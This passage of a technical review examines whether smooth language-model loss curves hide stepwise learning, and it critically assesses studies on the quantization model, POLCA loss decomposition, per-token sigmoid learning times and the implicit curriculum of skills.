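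Once researchers have a set of boundaries, they can usually find something to match them. Suppose they look at the language model's training run between steps 100 and 50,000 on a logarithmic scale, and count an event as a match if it falls within a factor of 1.25 of one of the four boundaries. An event at a random point on that scale would match about a quarter of the time. If they tried five unrelated events, the chance of at least one match would be nearly 80%.

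The results for the small language model are more convincing than this because several related measurements changed in a sensible order and the stages recurred across seeds. The researchers also left stage LM5 unexplained. But they chose most of their measurements knowing what Olsson and colleagues had found in the same kind of model, and they looked for changes after dividing the run into stages. They acknowledge that they have not shown a causal connection between degeneracy and development.

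A stronger test would fix the settings and the expected events in advance, then change when the circuit forms. Smeared keys make induction heads form earlier, and a penalty on induction suppresses them. If the boundaries of LM3 and LM4 moved or disappeared with the circuit while the earlier boundaries stayed put, that would be good evidence that the LLC was responding to the circuit itself. If the LM3 and LM4 boundaries didn't change, their match with induction heads would be a coincidence of timing.

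## Steps hidden inside a smooth loss curve

Induction heads leave a visible bump in the loss curve as they form, but Olsson and colleagues saw only one bump per run. The stages that Hoogland and colleagues found with the LLC hardly show in the loss. A smooth loss curve could be the sum of many small transitions that happen at different times. If it is, researchers might find new circuits by separating these transitions, without guessing beforehand what the circuits do.

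Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills during training, each instantly, and each skill lowers the loss by 0.002 nats. The loss falls by 2 nats in total, but the individual drops would be invisible on an ordinary graph because the loss varies by more than 0.002 nats from one batch to the next.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, produced this effect by training a network on 64 small tasks, some of which came up much more often than others. Each task was to work out whether two particular bits in a long string contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each task dropped sharply at its own time, but the average over all tasks fell smoothly, and its fall was 22.6 times as wide as the median task's. A smooth loss curve can therefore hide steps, but the researchers built this data set out of separate tasks, and ordinary text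 isn't divided that way.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn in this way too. They wanted to explain why average loss falls as a power law when models get larger or train on more data, even though some particular abilities appear suddenly. Their hypothesis has three parts:

- Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called *quanta*, and a model either has a given quantum or lacks it.
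- Models learn the most useful quanta first.
- The frequency with which quanta are useful follows a power law. The $k$-th most common one helps on a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

If $\alpha$ is 1, a model needs the second skill a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often. Suppose that learning skill $k$ removes $1/k^2$ nats from the loss. After $n$ skills, the loss still to be removed is

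$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k^2}$$

| Skills learned | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss left (nats) | 1.645 | 0.645 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

From 10 skills onwards, each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned reduces the remaining loss to about a tenth of its previous value, which is a power law. For other values of $\alpha$, the loss remaining after $n$ skills are learned is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.

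To predict how loss falls during training, Michaud and colleagues assume that the time a model takes to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill is useful. In the example, the tenth skill takes 100 times as long as the first, and the hundredth takes 10,000 times as long. Training for 100 times as many steps therefore cuts the remaining loss to a tenth. The drops in loss soon become tiny, with the hundredth skill removing only 0.0001 nats.

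Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 tasks like those in the study by Minniti and colleagues, with three relevant bits in each. As the theory predicted, each task's loss stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more common tasks, while the average loss followed a power law.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looks for skills in a language model. It takes 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and calculates the gradient for each, which is the direction of parameter change that would most increase the loss on that token. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model may be using the same parts to predict them. Grouping the tokens by gradient gave many clusters that made sense to a reader, including one in which the model continues a numbered sequence.

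The sizes of these clusters allow a rough test of the theory. Loss in the Pythia family falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, excluding the largest of the seven models, which doesn't fit the trend. If the theory is right, the frequency of skills should then fall with a slope of −1.08. The slope for the clusters was −1.24, which Michaud and colleagues consider consistent because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But the test is very weak, because a slope of −1.24 corresponds to an exponent of 0.24, about three times the measured one, and the margin of error covers every exponent from 0.04 to 0.44. The clusters also come from a finished model, so they can't show whether it learned each skill suddenly.

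According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network starts learning one skill when it finishes another. This model agrees better with published results, though the paper does not claim that it fully describes them. Michaud and colleagues had themselves suggested that skills might depend on one another. Minniti and colleagues build this into their theory, in which the order of learning depends on how often each skill is useful and how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows.

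### Tokens that need several skills

The derivation assumes that each token depends on at most one skill. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) later makes nearly the same assumption in trying to predict loss from model size and data together. If the assumption were true, the loss on any one token would show a single sharp drop.

Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens fell at one particular size, but for most tokens it fell at several. They borrow terms from genetics and call the first kind *monogenic*, since one skill seems to determine the result, and the second kind *polygenic*.

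Minniti and colleagues study a simple polygenic case. Each of their tasks combines two hidden yes-or-no values, and the answer is "no" only if both values are "yes". A network that has learned neither value can reach a loss of 0.56 nats at best, by always giving "yes" a probability of 75%. Learning one value settles the answer half the time and leaves even odds the other half, so the lowest possible loss falls to 0.35 nats. Once the network learns both, the loss can fall to zero. In the example they plot, the loss paused near 0.35 before dropping again. If a token depended on dozens of skills, its loss would fall in dozens of smaller steps and the curve would look smooth.

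The hypothesis is hard to test because no single loss curve could count against it. A sharp drop is taken as evidence for one skill, and a smooth decline as evidence for many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that smooth learning might be a simpler explanation. They also point out that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they did only one run for each model size. Testing the hypothesis requires a way to separate the contributions of different skills to the same token.

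### Splitting each token's loss with POLCA

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to find such hidden steps. POLCA treats training as movement through parameter space and divides each token's change in loss among the directions of movement. They assume that learning a skill moves the model in a particular direction, so a token that needs two skills should improve along two directions, perhaps at different times.

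The method has four steps:

1. **Choose the directions.** At regular intervals during training, the researchers find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. (Mathematically, these are leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.)
2. **Divide up the loss.** For each token $x$, direction $b$ and pair of successive checkpoints, they multiply the slope of the token's loss along $b$ by the distance the model moved along $b$:

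$$\text{POLCA}(x,b;\theta_t)\approx\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

   The full version adds a small correction for curvature.

3. **Add up the changes.** The running total for one token and one direction is its *projected loss*.
4. **Group the curves.** For each direction separately, a clustering program groups tokens whose projected losses change in similar ways. A token can therefore belong to one group for one direction and a different group for another.

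Suppose the slope of a token's loss is −3 nats per unit of distance along one direction, and the model moves 0.02 units that way. POLCA assigns a change of −0.06 nats to this direction. If movement along another direction raises the token's loss by 0.05 nats, the ordinary loss falls by only 0.01 nats, so its curve doesn't show the 0.06-nat drop.

The same example shows why a drop in projected loss is not necessarily a gain in ability. The model's prediction has improved by only 0.01 nats, regardless of the changes along individual directions. The researchers also discard every direction along which the average loss rises and then, for each remaining direction, every token whose loss rises along it. This second filter removes nearly half the tokens in their addition experiment and more than half in the English one. The remaining curves therefore all fall, though not necessarily suddenly.

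### Finding the carries in addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first applied POLCA to a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The model writes each answer as four digits, so 346 + 275 gives 0621. To get the tens digit right, it has to add 4, 7 and the 1 carried from the units. The researchers know which digits involve a carry, so they can check POLCA's clusters against the known carries.

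When they clustered the ordinary loss curves, they mostly recovered the digits' positions, since the model learns different positions at different times. The clusters did not separate digits with a carry from those without. With POLCA, one direction separated positions and another produced a cluster made up mainly of carries. They compared the best carry cluster from each method:

| Method | Share of carries in the best cluster | Clusters with a "hidden breakthrough" |
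|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss divided among single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

For random numbers, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits involve a carry, so the 51% for ordinary loss is hardly better than chance. POLCA's best cluster is far purer and contains 74% of the carries. The comparison favors POLCA because the researchers could pick its best cluster from 50 directions, while ordinary loss gives only one set of clusters. But the method that uses single parameters also had 50 tries and did worse.

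A random direction can pick out carries with 90% purity, so finding a carry cluster along some direction doesn't show that the direction corresponds to a carrying mechanism. Examples that involve a carry probably have similar gradients in much of the parameter space. The choice of direction affected the last column much more.

That column measures something weaker than its name suggests. To date the breakthrough in a curve $f$, the researchers find the step $t$ at which its change of slope is largest:

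$$\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

with $\Delta$ set to 100 steps. They call a cluster's breakthrough hidden if the average date is after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has levelled off. But every curve has a point where this quantity is largest, even one that declines slowly. The 36% is therefore the share of clusters that change late, and it doesn't show how many change suddenly. (For a falling curve, the formula as printed also picks the end of the fall, not its start.) The plotted curves for the carry cluster do show a faster change than the ordinary loss, which is better evidence.

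### Grammar in a small English model

The second experiment used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues computed 30 directions, dropped four along which the average loss rose, and clustered 12,600 tokens from other text.

To describe the clusters, a program tagged each token and the three before it by part of speech. A cluster got a simple label, such as "a token after punctuation", if one or two tags accounted for at least 70% of its tokens at any of these four positions. Of the 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers then refined the labels by reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster.

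One cluster contained places where the model predicts "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France", from similar-looking ones such as items in a list. As the projected loss fell for one group, it tended to rise for the other. Clustering the ordinary loss revealed only one simple skill, completing nouns that the tokenizer had split into several tokens, with breakthroughs only very early in training.

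These clusters suggest that the model learns different grammatical patterns at different times. They are weaker evidence than the addition results because there is no right answer to compare them with. The labels were chosen after the clustering, and a reader can often find something that ten examples have in common. The comparison with random directions also covers only addition, so it is unclear how many easily labeled clusters random directions would produce on English text.

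POLCA would be hard to use on a large model because finding the curvature directions takes a lot of compute and the method needs closely spaced checkpoints. The researchers suggest using directions that take less compute to find, but random ones rarely revealed late changes.

### A separate transition for every token

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu looked for steps in much larger models. They carried out more than 110 training runs with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. In the main run, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. The other runs varied the amount of text or the size of the model.

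The researchers followed the loss on each token in a fixed set of texts and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to it:

$$\ell_i(t)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))\big]$$

The curve starts on one plateau and ends on another, $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. The size of the drop between them is $\Delta_i$, its sharpness is $\lambda_i$, and its midpoint is the token's *learning time*, $\tau_i$. The model gets worse at predicting some tokens during training, so the fit also allows the curve to rise.

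A token that follows this curve contributes to the fall in average loss mainly around its own learning time, in a pulse. To find out what determines the shape of the overall curve, the Xiaohongshu team lined up the pulses of all the tokens and averaged them into one standard pulse, $g$. They then put a copy of it at every token's learning time and added up the copies:

$$-\frac{dL}{dt}\approx\int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

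where $p(\tau)$ is the distribution of learning times. The result closely matched the rate at which the loss really fell. It also matched when they replaced training steps with the amount of data or the size of the model. The number of tokens learned at each point fell roughly as a power law, so the team concludes that the power law in the loss comes mainly from *when* the model learns each token.

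An experiment with arithmetic problems supports this conclusion. With equal numbers of problems at ten levels of difficulty, the average loss fell in a nearly straight line instead of a power law. The model learned the levels in order, from easiest to hardest.

In real text, the model learned frequent tokens before rare ones. It also learned tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that required a long context. It learned books, papers and general web text early, and code last. At least in the examples the researchers show, the same token had a similar curve in three runs with different seeds, which suggests that its learning time isn't just noise.

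### Faster training from learning times

The team also used learning times to choose training data. They estimated these times for a billion tokens with a 290-million-parameter model, then ranked text samples by how many of their tokens the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the high-ranking samples and fewer of the low-ranking ones, validation loss fell 11% faster.

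Learning times therefore help predict which data will be useful next, but this doesn't require learning to happen in steps. In a further experiment, the team predicted how much each sample's loss would fall by fitting a *power law*, which is a smooth curve. Giving more weight to the samples with the largest predicted fall sped up training by about 12%, so a method that assumes gradual learning worked about as well as one that assumes a sudden change. The comparison doesn't directly test whether learning is gradual or sudden, because the sudden-change method fits curves to single tokens before ranking the samples, while the power-law method fits one curve to each whole sample.

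### How sharp the token curves are

A sigmoid always has a step, so fitting one to every token produces a learning time for every token. The fit supports sudden learning only if the steps are narrow and the sigmoids describe the data better than a gradual curve does.

The median sharpness is 0.313, and it ranges from 0.264 for English knowledge to 0.358 for code. A sigmoid takes $4.4/\lambda$ units to complete the middle 80% of its drop, or about 14 units for the median token and between 12 and 17 for the different kinds of text. The paper doesn't give the unit, so we can't tell from these values whether a typical token changes quickly or over much of the run. A typical transition would take 1,400 steps if one unit is 100 steps, and 14,000 if it is 1,000 steps.

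The median drop is 0.8 nats, so a typical token's probability slightly more than doubles. This is a substantial improvement, but much smaller than going from failing to predict a token to predicting it reliably.

The published measures of fit are for the average loss, not individual tokens. In a check on models with 19 million parameters, the reconstruction accounted for 96–99% of the variation in how fast the loss fell. Errors in individual fits tend to cancel in an average over many tokens, so the match could be this close even if sigmoids fit most tokens badly. The paper doesn't report how good the fit is for a typical token or what share of tokens fit poorly, and most of the individual curves it shows were chosen for their strong signal. The team has published a million token curves and its fitting code, so other researchers could calculate both missing figures.

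The reconstruction also doesn't test whether the pulses are narrow. It would work equally well with wide pulses if tokens learned early and tokens learned late had pulses of similar average shape. The team did find that the average pulse was almost identical for seven kinds of text, but averages over many tokens can match even when the individual pulses differ.

Some features of a sigmoid would also appear without a sudden change. Loss can't go below zero, so the curve for any token that the model learns to predict well must eventually flatten. Each token's loss starts at over 10 nats for a typical vocabulary and usually falls a long way in the first steps, so the upper plateau is a pause after an earlier drop. A fairer test would fit each token's loss with both a sigmoid and a gradual curve with the same number of parameters, then compare their predictions at checkpoints left out of the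 fitting.

### The order in which skills appear

If language models learn discrete skills that depend on one another, different models should learn them in a similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests this with 53 simple tasks, such as making a word plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite ones that combine them. One composite task, turning "run" into "RUNNING", requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters. The researchers call their hypothesis the *implicit curriculum* because nobody deliberately orders the training data.

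The researchers recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. The order was similar across ten models from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 projects, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. (The paper mentions nine models, but 45 pairs require ten.) Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. The agreement was much weaker when the researchers instead recorded when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They argue that a weak model can pass such a threshold without being able to do the task.

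Composite tasks usually appeared after their parts or at the same checkpoint (54 of 76 cases). The composite appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. The checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart, so some of the 54 may be ties that don't show which task came first.

The order would also arise if every skill improved gradually. Suppose a model gets the "-ing" form right 85% of the time and capital letters right 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. Both parts have passed the 80% threshold and the composite hasn't, although nothing has changed suddenly. The consistent order is therefore good evidence that some tasks are harder for models than others, but not that models learn them in sudden steps.

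The study also links the order to the models' internals. For each task, the researchers computed a function vector, the kind of task representation that function vector heads produce. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves, and the researchers could predict the curve for a composite task from those of the other tasks, with an average $R^2$ between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. They suggest that a circuit plausibly forms at the moment a task passes the threshold, but this is a conjecture because they didn't follow any component through training.

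The order in which networks learn tasks also depends on how often each task appears in training. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on simple tasks and on harder ones that could build on them. The networks learned the simple tasks first when both kinds appeared about equally often, but when the harder ones appeared five times as often, they learned most of those first, apparently by a more direct route. A step in the loss for the same task could therefore reflect different mechanisms in models trained on different data.

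### From a step in the loss to a circuit

Even a sharp drop in one token's loss doesn't show that a new circuit has formed, because the model may be using an existing circuit on new material. In the study of invented biographies, for example, a model that already had the right attention patterns could keep learning facts about new people, and each fact would lower the loss on a few tokens without any new mechanism. A single circuit can also affect many tokens, as the induction circuit does, and these may improve at different times if some need a stronger signal than others. So the number of steps in the loss is a poor guide to the number of circuits.

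None of the hidden steps found with POLCA, token sigmoids or the implicit curriculum has been traced to a circuit. Kangaslahti and colleagues hope researchers can use a direction in parameter space to find the mechanism behind a breakthrough, but they don't ablate anything to test this. The Xiaohongshu team studied only the loss.

Minniti and colleagues came closer, with a small transformer that turns digits into English number names. They looked for groups of predictions that improved together during training and found 13 candidate skills. They then built a second, simpler network around these skills, which matched the transformer's predictions 85% of the time. For each of its 39 small components, they used part of the data to choose a short description of when the component is active, then tested the description on the rest. The descriptions worked well for 23 components. Testing descriptions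 on separate data is a better check than naming a cluster after looking at all its members.

However, their method assumes that each skill is either relevant to a prediction or not. Removing the connections between skills damaged the simpler network, but that doesn't show that the transformer has the same connections. The researchers say this still needs testing, as does whether the same skills would appear in another run. They have not applied the method to ordinary text.

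Dahiya and Blondin found the best-understood hidden change in a language model by starting with a task, choosing between two names, rather than with the loss. They traced Pythia's temporary failure and recovery on this task to particular attention heads. The ordinary loss kept falling with no visible sign of the change, both in Pythia and in a second model that they trained separately. But they already had a test for the change, and the recovery took thousands of training steps, so this is not an example of a sudden change discovered by breaking down the loss.
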